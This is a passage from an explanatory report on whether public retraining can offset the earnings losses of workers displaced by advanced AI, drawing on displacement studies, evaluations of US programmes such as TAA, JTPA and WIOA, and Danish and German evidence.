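# Can Retraining Cushion Workers Displaced by Advanced AI?

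## Layoffs, earnings losses and what retraining is meant to do

Worker displacement is the loss of a steady job because the employer closes, shrinks or eliminates the position, not because of anything the worker did. Retraining, meaning courses or supervised work that teach a new occupation or update an old skill, has been a standard government response in the United States since the early 1960s. This report examines whether retraining could maintain the income of people who lose their jobs to advanced AI, get them back to work and restore their previous earnings. Most of the evidence comes from older shocks such as plant closures, import competition and recessions.

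### One worker over ten years

Suppose a 40-year-old man earning $50,000 a year is laid off after eight years at the same firm. Assume for simplicity that his pay would have stayed at $50,000 after inflation had the firm kept him. His displacement loss each year is the gap between $50,000 and what he actually earns, adjusted for inflation.

A displaced worker's earnings can start to fall before he loses the job, as business slackens and the firm sends people home for weeks at a time. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that displaced workers in Pennsylvania began to earn less than they otherwise would have about three years before the layoff. By the last quarter before it, they were earning roughly a sixth less.

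He is then laid off in a recession. If his losses match the average estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), he earns about $30,500 in the first year. By the third year he earns about $37,000, if unemployment was 9 per cent when he lost the job. After ten years he earns between $40,000 and $42,500, and the gap is closing slowly if at all. If he had been laid off while the economy was growing, he would have started at about $37,500 and reached about $45,000 after ten years. Economists call this pattern "dip, drop, and partial recovery".

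### How large the losses are, and how researchers measure them

The Pennsylvania study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan is still the reference point for this field. They followed the quarterly pay of a 5 per cent sample of the state's wage and salary earners from 1974 to 1986. They focused on people who had been with one firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986, after it had shrunk by more than 30 per cent from its late-1970s peak. People who leave a collapsing firm have mostly not quit or performed badly. The comparison group was workers with similarly long service who stayed with their firms. Six years after the layoff, the displaced workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than the comparison implied, a loss of 25 per cent of their old pay. The gap had hardly narrowed after the third year.

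The long pay histories matter because pay had already fallen before the layoff. A researcher who measured only from the final year would have put the loss at little more than half its size. But the sample leaves out anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, so the 25 per cent figure describes only people who earned some wages every year. About a fifth of long-serving workers who left their firms never reappeared in Pennsylvania's wage records. Some had retired, moved away or become self-employed, and others had found no work.

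Pittsburgh's high unemployment, which averaged 13.5 per cent in 1982 and 1983, appears to explain only part of displaced workers' earnings losses. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average long-term loss would have been only 30 per cent smaller if the labour market across Pennsylvania had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

Davis and von Wachter extended this research to the whole country and a much longer period. They used Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 for men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs when it cut its workforce by 30 per cent or more. Men displaced in recessions lost 39 per cent of their previous earnings in the first year and were still 15 to 20 per cent down ten to twenty years later. For men displaced in expansions, the figures were 25 per cent and about 10 per cent. The total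 loss over twenty years, discounted at 5 per cent a year, was 1.4 years of previous pay when national unemployment was below 6 per cent and 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent. For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 or $140,000.

This sensitivity to the state of the labour market probably applies to AI more than anything specific to factories does. If AI removes jobs here and there while other employers are hiring, the lower figure is the better guide. The higher figure is more relevant if AI removes many jobs within a few years, though even that may be too low.

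Some evidence also covers the kind of office work that AI now affects. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people with at least six years at one employer who lost their jobs in Washington State between 2008 and 2010. About 41 per cent of them came from information, finance, property, professional services, management and administrative support, whereas three-quarters of the Pennsylvania sample came from manufacturing. Five years later they earned 16 per cent less than comparable workers who had kept their jobs. Washington, unlike most states, records hours worked, so the economists could separate the effects of hours and hourly pay. In the first year, nearly all of the loss came from working fewer hours. By the fifth year, finding work again had made up much of the early loss, and 55 per cent of what remained came from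 lower hourly pay.

Outside the United States the losses vary widely. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, used official records from seven European countries and the same method in each to compare displaced workers with similar workers who had not lost a job. Five years after the layoff, earnings were about 10 per cent lower in Denmark and Sweden and about 30 per cent lower in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Most of the difference between countries came from people who never returned to work. After five years, displaced workers were 20 percentage points more likely than their matches to be without a job in the southern countries, and 5 points more likely in Scandinavia. Lombardi, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Mass layoffs across 15 economies reveal unequal reallocation costs*, also found lasting losses. Workers from high-emission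 industries lost 51 per cent of their income in the year of the layoff and were still 23 per cent down five years later. Workers from other industries lost 39 per cent in the first year.

These percentages all depend on which workers the researchers compare the displaced with. Bertheau and colleagues found that requiring the comparison workers to stay with one employer throughout can double the estimated loss. The Pennsylvania and Washington studies both imposed a similar requirement. It suited Jacobson and colleagues' aim of measuring the loss against keeping the job indefinitely, but it is a demanding standard. For a job that AI would have eliminated within a few years anyway, a comparison with workers who face the ordinary risks of the labour market is arguably fairer, and it gives a smaller estimated loss.

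Average losses may also hide large differences between workers. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied firm closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, and concluded that a minority with catastrophic losses pulls the average down. Most of the others recovered quickly, according to the same team's *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025). The American evidence doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Davis and von Wachter report that the median displaced worker there loses about as much as the average one, and for longer. If the German pattern holds for AI, help could go to fewer people, but they would be hard to identify in time, because age, education and sex explained only a small part of who did badly, even among workers let go by the same firm.

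### Who finds work again

The United States surveys displaced workers every two years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. In January 2026, 66.1 per cent of them were working again, 18.3 per cent were unemployed, and 15.7 per cent had left the labour force. The re-employment rate was 72.9 per cent for people aged 25 to 54, 57.3 per cent for those aged 55 to 64, and 38.6 per cent for those aged 65 and over.

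Among people who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 per cent two years earlier. The survey can't show long-run earnings losses because it has no comparison group and some respondents had lost their jobs only weeks before. It is more useful for showing how quickly people find new work.

The survey also does not show how many of these jobs were lost to AI. Respondents could give three reasons: their position or shift was abolished (44.4 per cent), the plant or company closed or moved (32.6 per cent), or there was not enough work (22.9 per cent). AI could have caused any of the three.

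Researchers who want to know which workers AI might affect therefore tend to start from the tasks that make up each occupation. They typically judge how much AI could do or speed up each task, then combine the judgements into a score for the occupation, called its *AI exposure*. A high score does not mean that jobs will disappear. Bookkeepers could score high whether their firm dismisses half of them or keeps them all and takes on more clients. The scores also go out of date quickly, because they depend on what AI could do when researchers made them.

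### What retraining could repair

Whether training can help depends partly on why the losses last. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 paper by the researchers who did the Pennsylvania study, gives two main reasons. Long-serving workers know their employer's processes, products and people, and other employers pay little for that knowledge. Many firms also fill their better jobs by promoting from within, so someone who loses a senior post may have to start again near the bottom elsewhere. Other economists add a third reason, which is that some firms pay everybody more than their competitors would, and a worker who leaves such a firm loses the premium.

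Training can supply new skills, but it can't restore seniority, and it recovers a lost employer premium only if it leads to a better-paying employer. Its value therefore depends on why pay fell, and researchers disagree about that. Lachowska and colleagues traced only a quarter of the fall in hourly pay in Washington to lost employer premiums, and thought lost skills, or the loss of an unusually good fit between worker and firm, more important. Bertheau and colleagues traced between about 35 per cent (in Spain) and almost all (in Portugal) of the fall in wages to the employer. The Washington results suggest that teaching valuable skills would address at least part of the problem, while the Portuguese results suggest that placing workers in good firms would help more than the training itself.

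A year of ordinary schooling raises earnings by roughly 10 per cent. According to the 2005 article, if retraining worked as well, a worker who had lost 20 per cent of previous pay would need about two years of it to recover the loss, and very few public programmes provide close to that much.

Retraining comes in several forms. *Classroom training* covers vocational courses, often at a community college, and basic education for people who lack it. In *on-the-job training*, an employer hires the worker and teaches the job, and the government pays part of the cost. An *apprenticeship* combines a paid job with formal instruction, usually over a longer period and towards a recognised qualification. A *sector programme* is designed with employers in one high-demand industry, screens its applicants and places its graduates in that industry. The same offices usually also provide *job search assistance*,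 which offers counselling, job listings and help with applications but teaches no new occupation. *The Effect of Job Displacement on College Enrollment* (Minaya, Moore and Scott-Clayton, 2020) estimates that only about one displaced worker in a hundred in Ohio enrolled in a public college because of the layoff.

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), which comes up repeatedly in the debate, is the main US federal law on job training. It gives states formula grants for training and for career services that any adult may use. Since August 2025, the Department of Labor has encouraged states to spend some of this money on AI skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*.

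Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is narrower and more generous. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes what it offers people who lost jobs to foreign competition. They can get paid training and income support that can last 130 weeks when combined with unemployment insurance. From age 50, they can also get *wage insurance*, which covers half the gap between old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. TAA has taken no new groups of workers since 1 July 2022, and a bill to revive it has been with a House committee since March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

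### Three falls in earnings that are easy to confuse

Anyone who plots the pay of people in these programmes will see it fall, and the fall can have three different causes.

The *displacement loss* is the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what the old job would have paid. It exists whether or not the worker trains, and it can last for decades.

The *Ashenfelter dip*, named after the economist Orley Ashenfelter, is the fall in earnings that future trainees show shortly before they enrol. It occurs because people look for training when things have gone badly, such as after a layoff, an illness or a cut in hours. An illness or a cut in hours may pass without any training, so simply comparing trainees' pay before and after a programme can make the programme look better than it was. Lachowska and colleagues also use the term for the fall in pay before a layoff, which is part of the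 displacement loss and also happens to people who never enrol in training.

The *lock-in effect* is the income trainees lose during a course because they spend less time working and looking for work. It can easily exceed the fees. Jacobson and colleagues' 2005 article gives the example of a 20-month programme with $30,000 in direct costs and about $40,000 in lost earnings. The *payback period* is the time it takes after training for higher pay to make up for the lost income.

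The three can overlap for one person. Suppose the man on $50,000 could take a $35,000 job right after his layoff, but instead enrols in a full-time course for a year and earns $8,000 from weekend work. He earns $42,000 less that year than he did before. The layoff accounts for $15,000 of the loss and the course for the other $27,000. A researcher with only trainees' records would see his pay collapse in the months before he enrolled and call it an Ashenfelter dip, but could not tell from the dip alone how much of it would last.

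### What would count as a cushion

Retraining can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to apply three separate tests.

*Income during the trough* is a worker's combined wages and benefits between the layoff and the next steady job. American unemployment insurance replaces about half of lost earnings, typically for up to six months. Training on its own reduces this income because trainees search less for work while enrolled (the lock-in effect), unless someone pays them to attend.

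*Time to a new job* is how long a worker waits for steady work. Researchers often measure it by the share of people re-employed by a given date. Full-time courses tend to lengthen the wait because trainees usually put off work until they finish. Lombardi and colleagues suggest that job search assistance or hiring subsidies may suit workers with large immediate losses better than long training programmes.

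*Earnings in the long run* means pay five or ten years later, compared with what the worker would have earned in the old job. This matters because most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay after they are back at work. Comparing pay with the old job sets a harder standard than the one evaluators normally use, which is whether trainees earn more than similar people who did not train. A programme that costs $3,000 a head and raises pay by 2 or 3 per cent may be a good investment, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, but someone who has lost 20 per cent of previous pay would still be missing most of it.

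## The case that retraining pays if workers are given time

Economists who defend retraining accept that displacement causes large and lasting losses. They argue that a long-serving worker has lost the use of skills that only the old employer valued, and that substantial training, closer to a year of study than a fortnight, can replace some of them with skills that other employers want. A mid-career worker then has twenty or more years to use the new skills. These economists attribute much of retraining's poor reputation to judging it too soon. Nearly all the costs come in the first year or two, while modest gains follow every year after that, so evaluations that cover only two or three years include the costs but miss most of the gains.

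Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2003), in *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?*, put the decision to retrain in a form equivalent to this inequality. Training pays if

δ × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴺ] / r > C

Here δ is the amount training adds to yearly earnings, N is the number of working years left, r is the interest rate after inflation, and C is the cost, including the pay a student gives up. The rest of the left-hand side converts a dollar a year for N years into its value today. Suppose a year at college costs $19,000 in all and adds $2,000 a year to pay. At 4 per cent interest, the extra pay is worth about $5,500 after three years, $19,000 after a little over twelve, and $31,000 after twenty-five. An evaluator who stopped after three years would record a loss of more than $13,000 on a course that eventually returns about one and a half times its cost.

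The calculation holds only if δ is real and lasts, and the main evidence for both comes from matching people's college records to their pay.

### A year of college in Washington State

In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2002) studied about 97,000 people in Washington State who lost their jobs between 1990 and 1994 after at least three years with the same employer. They linked each person's quarterly pay to transcripts from the state's community colleges and found that about 16,000 of them had earned some credits by 1996. These students were in their mid-thirties on average, about half had been to college before, and most paid their own way. They typically completed 30 credits, two-thirds of a full-time year.

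The comparison group was the other 81,000 or so workers, who had also lost long-held jobs but earned no credits. The two groups differed in age, sex, education and industry, so comparing their pay directly would have meant little. The economists therefore used a model that allowed each worker their own starting level and growth rate of earnings, and let the earnings loss from the layoff vary with characteristics such as age, sex and industry. They then measured how far pay after college departed from the path the model predicted.

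In one version of the model, people who completed even a single credit went on to earn 5 to 7 per cent more than expected, which is too much for one course to explain. The researchers concluded that people who attend college probably differ from people who don't in ways the records miss, so they excluded this "just showing up" effect and counted only what each further credit added. This is a cautious choice, since some students may have found work through people they met at college.

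The table below shows their estimates of how much a full year of credits adds to long-run earnings. The row for older workers comes from the 2003 paper, which used a smaller sample and followed earnings until 2000.

| Long-run gain from one year of credits | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All courses | 9% | 13% |
| Maths, science, health, technical trades and professions | 14% | 29% |
| All other courses | about 4%, possibly zero | about 4%, possibly zero |
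| All courses, workers aged 35 and over | 8% | 10% |

The type of course mattered more than anything else. The technical courses in the second row include air-conditioner repair and software development, while the third row covers humanities, business, sales, basic skills and English for non-native speakers. Jacobson and colleagues put the full cost of a year's study at about $19,000 for a man and $18,000 for a woman. At that cost, the technical courses earned society a return of roughly 10 per cent a year for men and 17 per cent for women, while those in the third row cost more than they returned. The mix that students actually chose returned about $1.07 for each dollar spent. About a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly pay and the rest from working more. That weakens the case for retraining a little, because some of the extra work may have come at the expense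 of people who had not trained.

The Washington records also show how easily a short study can mislead. In the quarter after leaving college, men earned $453 less than they would have earned without it, and women $334 less. Pay overtook the expected path before the end of the third quarter and eventually settled at about $385 a quarter above it for men and $220 for women. When the economists ignored this slow start and simply averaged over the follow-up period, the estimated gains fell to $140 and $55. (These figures come from a simpler version of the model than the one behind the table.)

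Jacobson and colleagues found that, for workers aged 35 and over, the gains grew over the years after college and showed no sign of fading. It was less clear whether the investment was worthwhile. The return to society was about 11 per cent a year if older students would have earned nothing while studying. After accounting for the pay they were estimated to have lost, the return could be below 2 per cent for men and as low as 4 per cent for women. Older students gained about as much per year of study as younger ones, but had fewer years left to benefit.

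Both Washington samples include only people who stayed in the state's workforce throughout, so they leave out anyone who gave up looking for work, whether or not they had trained. The estimates therefore describe what college did for people who kept working, and give little evidence on whether it kept people in work who would otherwise have left.

### Ten years of pay in Ohio

Leung and Pei (2023), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, say theirs is the first study in almost twenty years of unemployed Americans at community colleges. They used records of 1.9 million unemployment insurance claims in Ohio between 2004 and 2011. In about 72,000 cases, or 4 per cent, the claimant enrolled at a public community college or technical centre within two years of losing their job.

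Leung and Pei matched each student with the most similar claimant who had not enrolled. The two had to be of the same sex, to have lost their jobs in the same quarter, and to have both worked in manufacturing or both outside it. They also needed nearly the same estimated probability of enrolling, which Leung and Pei based on three years of quarterly pay before the layoff, pay between the layoff and the start of the course, and details such as age, race, industry, length of service and local unemployment.

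The students earned less than their matches for about two years. In the third and fourth years they earned $348 a quarter more, or 6 per cent. Leung and Pei could follow the students who had enrolled by the third quarter of 2007 for longer, and in the tenth year that group was earning 13 per cent more than its matches. This is the most direct support for the argument about time, because a two-year study of the same records would have found a loss and a four-year study a small gain.

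More demanding courses lowered earnings more at first and raised them more later. Students at technical centres, who were much more likely to finish with a qualification, earned 22 per cent less in the first two years than the workers they were matched with, and 10 per cent more in the third and fourth. Community college students earned 6 per cent less and then 6 per cent more over the same periods.

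Most of the gain came from working more often. Four years after enrolling, students were 9 percentage points more likely than their matches to be working in a new industry, and these switchers accounted for the whole difference in pay. Many had moved into healthcare, where the number of extra workers closely matched the number who had taken health courses.

The gains depended on when the course ended. People who lost their jobs in 2006 and 2007 tended to finish in the Great Recession, and they showed no clear gain in the third and fourth years. Those who lost their jobs in 2010 or early 2011 looked for work in a recovering economy and gained 8 to 12 per cent. If AI removes many jobs within a few years, early trainees could likewise finish when few employers are hiring. Former manufacturing workers gained 2 per cent, against 9 per cent for everyone else, though Leung and Pei expected those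 gains to grow because so many of the workers were starting again in a different industry.

At these rates, the average student recovered their own costs eight years after enrolling, and society recovered the full cost after fourteen. If the tenth-year gain lasted until retirement, each dollar a student spent would return $6.05, and each dollar spent by students and taxpayers together would return $2.44. Nobody has yet observed those later years. The average student was about 35, and a 55-year-old on the same path would be 69 before society broke even.

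### Are students simply different people?

The obvious objection to both studies is that workers chose whether to enrol, so those who went to college may have been more ambitious and would have done better without it.

Jacobson and colleagues tested their Washington model by checking whether college appeared to affect pay before it started. They found that between losing their jobs and starting their courses, future students earned less than the model predicted, and the shortfall was larger for those who went on to earn more credits. College can't affect earlier pay, so the model was missing something about who enrols. The economists thought this made their estimates too low, because people who were doing unusually badly would probably have continued to do badly without training. That is plausible, but if the drop in pay was temporary, known as an Ashenfelter dip, the estimates would be too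 high.

Leung and Pei had a better defence. Everyone in their sample had lost a job, and they matched people on what they earned right up to the start of the course. When they left out pay between the layoff and enrolment, the 6 per cent gain became a 4 per cent loss. They had also tried the method on data from the National JTPA Study, a randomised trial of an earlier federal training programme. It performed well there for people with a recent work history, the group most like their Ohio sample. Some of the people who did not enrol probably had a job offer or expected their old employer to take them back, which would raise the comparison group's earnings and make the gain from college look smaller.

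None of this can rule out differences in motivation or family circumstances that don't show up in past pay. Ruling those out requires random or nearly random assignment to training.

### A lottery inside Trade Adjustment Assistance

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found such a lottery in the way the Department of Labor handled claims for TAA. Before anyone could draw benefits, the workers, their union, their employer or a state career centre had to petition the department. A supervisor assigned each petition to an investigator, mainly according to who had the time, though experience with the company or industry also played a part. The investigator then decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs. Some investigators were far more willing than others to approve doubtful cases, so two groups of workers from the same industry could get different answers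 because different investigators handled their petitions.

Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of all their other cases that they approved. After allowing for industry and the investigator's experience, a 10-percentage-point difference in leniency changed a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. Leniency had almost no connection with workers' earlier pay, age or education, as one would expect if workers were assigned to investigators at random.

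The final step is to divide the difference in earnings by the difference in approval rates. Suppose strict investigators approve 40 petitions in 100 and lenient ones approve 60, and workers whose cases went to lenient investigators later earn $200 a year more on average. Only 20 workers in every 100 got a different decision because of the investigator, so the whole difference must come from them, and approval raised their earnings by an average of $1,000 a year. Hyman used a more elaborate version of this calculation on census pay records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, following them for up to ten years after the decision.

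Simple comparisons wrongly suggested that TAA lowered earnings, because approved workers earned $964 a year less after the training period than workers whose petitions had failed. When Hyman used only the differences in approval due to the investigators, the estimated effect was strongly positive. Workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and one-third from higher pay. An earlier evaluation that followed TAA participants for only four years reached a mostly negative conclusion.

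In counties with above-average unemployment, approval for the programme also made workers 20 percentage points more likely to leave their local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The usual rates were about 26 and 23 per cent. Gains in these counties were almost double those elsewhere, which fits the idea that training helped most where workers had few jobs to return to.

There is reason to trust the direction of Hyman's result more than its size. The lottery decided whether workers qualified for TAA, but only 25 to 45 per cent of those who qualified enrolled, according to an estimate Hyman cites. Even at 45 per cent, a gain of $50,000 per approved worker would mean more than $110,000 for each participant, and participants had earned only about $27,000 a year before the layoff. Hyman reads this as a sign that the $50,000 estimate understates the benefit of training.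 It could equally mean that approval raised earnings in some way other than training, or that the estimate is too high.

Approval also gave workers who enrolled about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment pay. Hyman credits the training with the lasting gains because approved workers did not put off looking for work and their higher earnings continued long after the benefits ended. The abstract of the 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* draws the same conclusion. The inference is reasonable, but the lottery assigned both benefits together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

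### Why the TAA gain faded

By the tenth year, approved and rejected workers were earning the same, so the $50,000 had built up over the middle years and would not grow further. In the inequality above, δ had fallen to zero, which limits how many years the worker has to recover the cost.

Hyman estimated the return to society at between 0 and 9.1 per cent a year, after counting training costs, lost pay and the side effects of longer benefits. The range depends on how much economic damage the taxes that pay for TAA are assumed to do. If each dollar raised costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the return is 9.1 per cent, and at 75 cents it is zero. For the workers, who gave up pay but did not pay for the courses, the return was 49.5 per cent.

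Defenders of retraining reply that the courses were too short. Hyman grouped the states by how many weeks their TAA participants typically trained, and found that the gains faded only in the states with shorter training. About 62 per cent of participants took vocational programmes, most of them shorter than a college degree, and Hyman concluded that they had learned skills that were in demand for a while and then became obsolete. The comparison between states is weaker evidence than the main result because longer training was not randomly assigned, and the states that provided it may have differed in other ways.

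The jobs that people trained for make it plausible that some of their new skills became obsolete. Between 2001 and 2007 the most common were computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. The first three are routine office jobs of the kind that software was already taking over. People who trained for them in 2003 could easily have found their skills worth much less by 2013, and AI could shorten that period considerably.

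The gap Hyman measured may instead have closed because the rejected workers caught up. Most of the gain from TAA came from being in work more often, so it would have shrunk as the rejected workers found steady jobs, even if the trainees' skills had kept all their value. In that case, TAA brought forward a recovery that would have come anyway. That would still help someone with a mortgage a good deal, but it would achieve less than repairing a lasting loss. The college studies suggest that retraining can have a more lasting effect. The gains in Washington kept growing for about eight years after college, and those in Ohio rose until the ninth year after enrolment and slipped only slightly in the tenth.

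### Longer training in Germany and Denmark

Evidence from Europe suggests that long courses have lasting effects. *Long-run effects of public sector sponsored training in West Germany* (Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch, 2005) compared participants in government-funded training with similar non-participants for more than seven years. Every type of programme reduced employment at first but had a positive effect over about four years. Programmes lasting around two years raised the chance of being in work by more than 10 percentage points, and the gain appeared to last, but they also had a large lock-in effect. As in Ohio, these results depend on the records capturing whatever made people enrol.

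The largest gains come from Denmark, where workers who could no longer do their old jobs took full degrees. In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) studied people physically injured in accidents at work. Some Danish vocational qualifications give direct entry to a bachelor's programme and others don't. In their example, a trained carpenter can go straight into a degree in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener would first need three more years of school. Injured carpenters and gardeners are alike in many ways, but the carpenters can retrain much more easily, and the economists used differences of this kind to estimate what the degree was worth.

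Higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs, where they earned 25 per cent more than before the accident. That meets the hardest test for a cushion, restoring the old level of pay. In an earlier draft, from 2023, Humlum and colleagues calculated that the subsidies paid for themselves four times over. In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato estimate that retraining prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and that better mental health and benefits to partners added 83 per cent to the direct gain in earnings.

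Denmark achieved this with a level of support few displaced Americans could expect. The degrees take three to four years and are "not short or cheap", as Humlum told the American Economic Association. Tuition is almost free, and injured workers receive a basic income while they study.

The Danish workers also had an advantage that someone displaced by AI may lack. An accident can leave a carpenter unable to lift and climb, but the carpenter keeps their knowledge of buildings, and Humlum and colleagues found that injured workers chose degrees that built on their earlier training and experience. A bookkeeper replaced by an AI system can still do the work as well as before, but employers will pay less for it, and a degree that builds on bookkeeping may lead to other jobs that AI can also do.

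## The case that retraining's record is too weak to rely on

Sceptics can accept that long courses helped injured workers in Denmark and unemployed people in Ohio, but doubt that existing government programmes would do as much for people who lose their jobs to AI. Jacobs (2025), an Oxford doctoral student writing for the Brookings Institution think tank, makes this case from the American record in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*. Jacobs urges policymakers to stop assuming that public retraining will help people keep their jobs or find new ones.

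That record goes back to the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which Congress passed partly out of worry about automation. Between 1963 and 1972 it paid to train 1.9 million people. Men typically trained as machinists, car mechanics and welders, and women for clerical jobs. Congress has redesigned the system several times since, including through the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) in 1998 and WIOA in 2014.

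The official statistics that make the current system look successful have no comparison group. In 2023, 70 per cent of people who had left the core WIOA programmes were working two and four quarters later, but nobody can tell how many would have found work anyway. Sceptics therefore rely mainly on randomised trials, which offer places by chance so that people who get an offer and people who don't start out alike in motivation as well as in past pay.

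### Trials of the federal programmes

The National JTPA Study tested the programme as local agencies normally ran it. Between 1987 and 1989, 16 agencies randomly assigned about 20,600 eligible applicants to two groups. Two-thirds could enter the programme, and the rest had to stay out of it for 18 months. The applicants were poor, and the programme offered classroom courses, on-the-job training and job search assistance, usually for a few months at most. The evaluators compared the two groups' earnings over 30 months.

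Jacobs writes that participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and that any gains were short-lived. The first claim is too harsh for adults. Over the 30 months, women who enrolled earned about 15 per cent more than they would have without the programme, and men about 8 per cent more, although the estimate for men was barely statistically significant. Young people who had left school gained nothing. The second claim is better supported. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the differences in the same people's earnings were no longer statistically significant after five years.

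The trial of JTPA's successor is more relevant to AI because it covered displaced workers as well as poor adults. From 2011 to 2013 the evaluators assigned more than 35,000 jobseekers in 28 local areas to one of three levels of service. Some could use only basic services such as job listings, others could also see a counsellor one to one, and most could also get money for a course. The evaluators could estimate what the training money added by comparing the last two groups.

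Counselling raised employment and earnings, as Jacobs reports, but the offer of training money added nothing measurable within 30 months. *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the government's main training programmes ineffective and criticises the Labor Department for releasing the results on Election Day in 2016, months after the report was finished. But those were the 15-month results, and someone who had taken a year's course would barely have started looking for work by then. Even 30 months is early, since the college students in Ohio needed more than two years to overtake similar claimants.

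The trial is also weaker evidence about training than it appears, because many people in the other groups found courses without WIA's money. Suppose 50 of every 100 people with the offer take a course, and so do 40 of every 100 without it, so that only ten in a hundred train because of the offer. If the course adds $2,000 a year to each of their earnings, the average difference between the groups is only $200, which even a large trial can miss. Jacobs himself calls the WIA evidence inconclusive. The trial is a good test of whether offering training money on top of counselling pays off quickly, but it gives only weak evidence on whether courses raise pay.

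Job Corps is the most intensive of the three programmes. It gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 around eight months of schooling and vocational training, mostly in residential centres. Evaluators sampled eligible applicants nationwide between late 1994 and early 1996, then gave about 9,400 access and kept about 6,000 out for three years. In the third and fourth years, participants earned about 12 per cent more than they would have otherwise and were arrested less often. Tax records later showed that the earnings gain disappeared after the fourth year, except among those who were 20 or older when they applied.

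### Trade-displaced workers after four years

The workers in the evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) are the closest match to those an employer might replace with AI. Peter Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica, a research firm, compared TAA participants in 26 states with similar unemployed workers outside the programme, and followed both groups for four years after they lost their jobs. For the first two years the participants were much less likely to be working, the lock-in effect one would expect from long courses. After four years they were still working somewhat less and earning slightly less. Only 37 per cent of those who had trained held a job in the occupation they had trained for. Schochet and colleagues estimated the net cost to society at roughly $54,000 per participant.

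They also warned that the timing was unlucky, because many participants finished their courses during the Great Recession, whereas the workers they were matched with had mostly gone back to work before it began. Leung and Pei saw the same problem in Ohio. Four bad years under TAA are therefore weak evidence about training in an ordinary labour market. The result is still relevant to AI, since the workers it displaces could face the same problem.

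Matching may also have distorted the result, because people who take up two years of training and income support may be those with the worst prospects. Schochet and colleagues could match workers on past pay and other recorded details, but not on whether somebody had a promising interview the following week. Simple comparisons made TAA look harmful in Hyman's study too, until he instead used the effectively random assignment of cases to investigators.

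Evidence on displaced workers also gives the sceptics some support. A large matched comparison of WIA trainees found clear gains in earnings and employment over three years for people in the programme for poor adults, but not for those in the programme for displaced workers. This counts against the hope that established workers will do better than the average trainee. Three years may again be too short to show the gains, though, since displaced workers give up more pay to train.

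### Fifty-six trials taken together

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a review of this evidence by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an Anthropic economist. They pooled 56 randomised American studies and also looked at European trials. On average, offering someone a training place raised their chance of being in work by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000.

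The government gets more than half of that money back through higher taxes and lower benefit payments, and Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that the programmes roughly break even overall. The credibility of that estimate depends on how long the gains last. By the formula in the previous section, at 4 per cent interest, an extra $1,000 a year must last almost nineteen years to cover $13,000. The JTPA gains were hard to detect after five years, and most of the Job Corps gains had also disappeared by then.

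A retraining programme can break even and still replace little of what a displaced worker loses. The man on $50,000 whose earnings were still $7,500 to $10,000 a year lower a decade after his layoff would recover between a tenth and an eighth of his loss through retraining. The effect on employment is similarly small relative to the number out of work. Of the 3.3 million Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025, roughly 1.1 million were not working in January 2026. If the government had offered all 3.3 million a training place, with average results, between 66,000 and 99,000 more people would have been in work, at a cost of about $43 billion.

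Roodman and Massenkoff reach a similar conclusion. Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment, quotes them as writing that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". They also say Job Corps had essentially no impact, which is fair for most participants' later earnings but overlooks the older participants.

Other reviews produce similar averages. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank in 2022, covers 40 programmes that taught skills to unemployed people and puts the average gain in the chance of finding a job at 2.6 percentage points. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies?* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 trials from around the world of training and other help for jobseekers. About a third of its 668 estimates were positive and statistically significant.

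Roodman and Massenkoff left out community colleges, apprenticeships and vocational courses in high schools, according to Work Shift. The courses they included took about six months on average and mostly prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. Their average result therefore doesn't contradict the gains that Jacobson and colleagues found in Washington State or Leung and Pei found in Ohio, because both studies were about colleges. Still, a government that had to act quickly would probably offer many displaced workers a short stand-alone course.

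### The programmes with much larger gains

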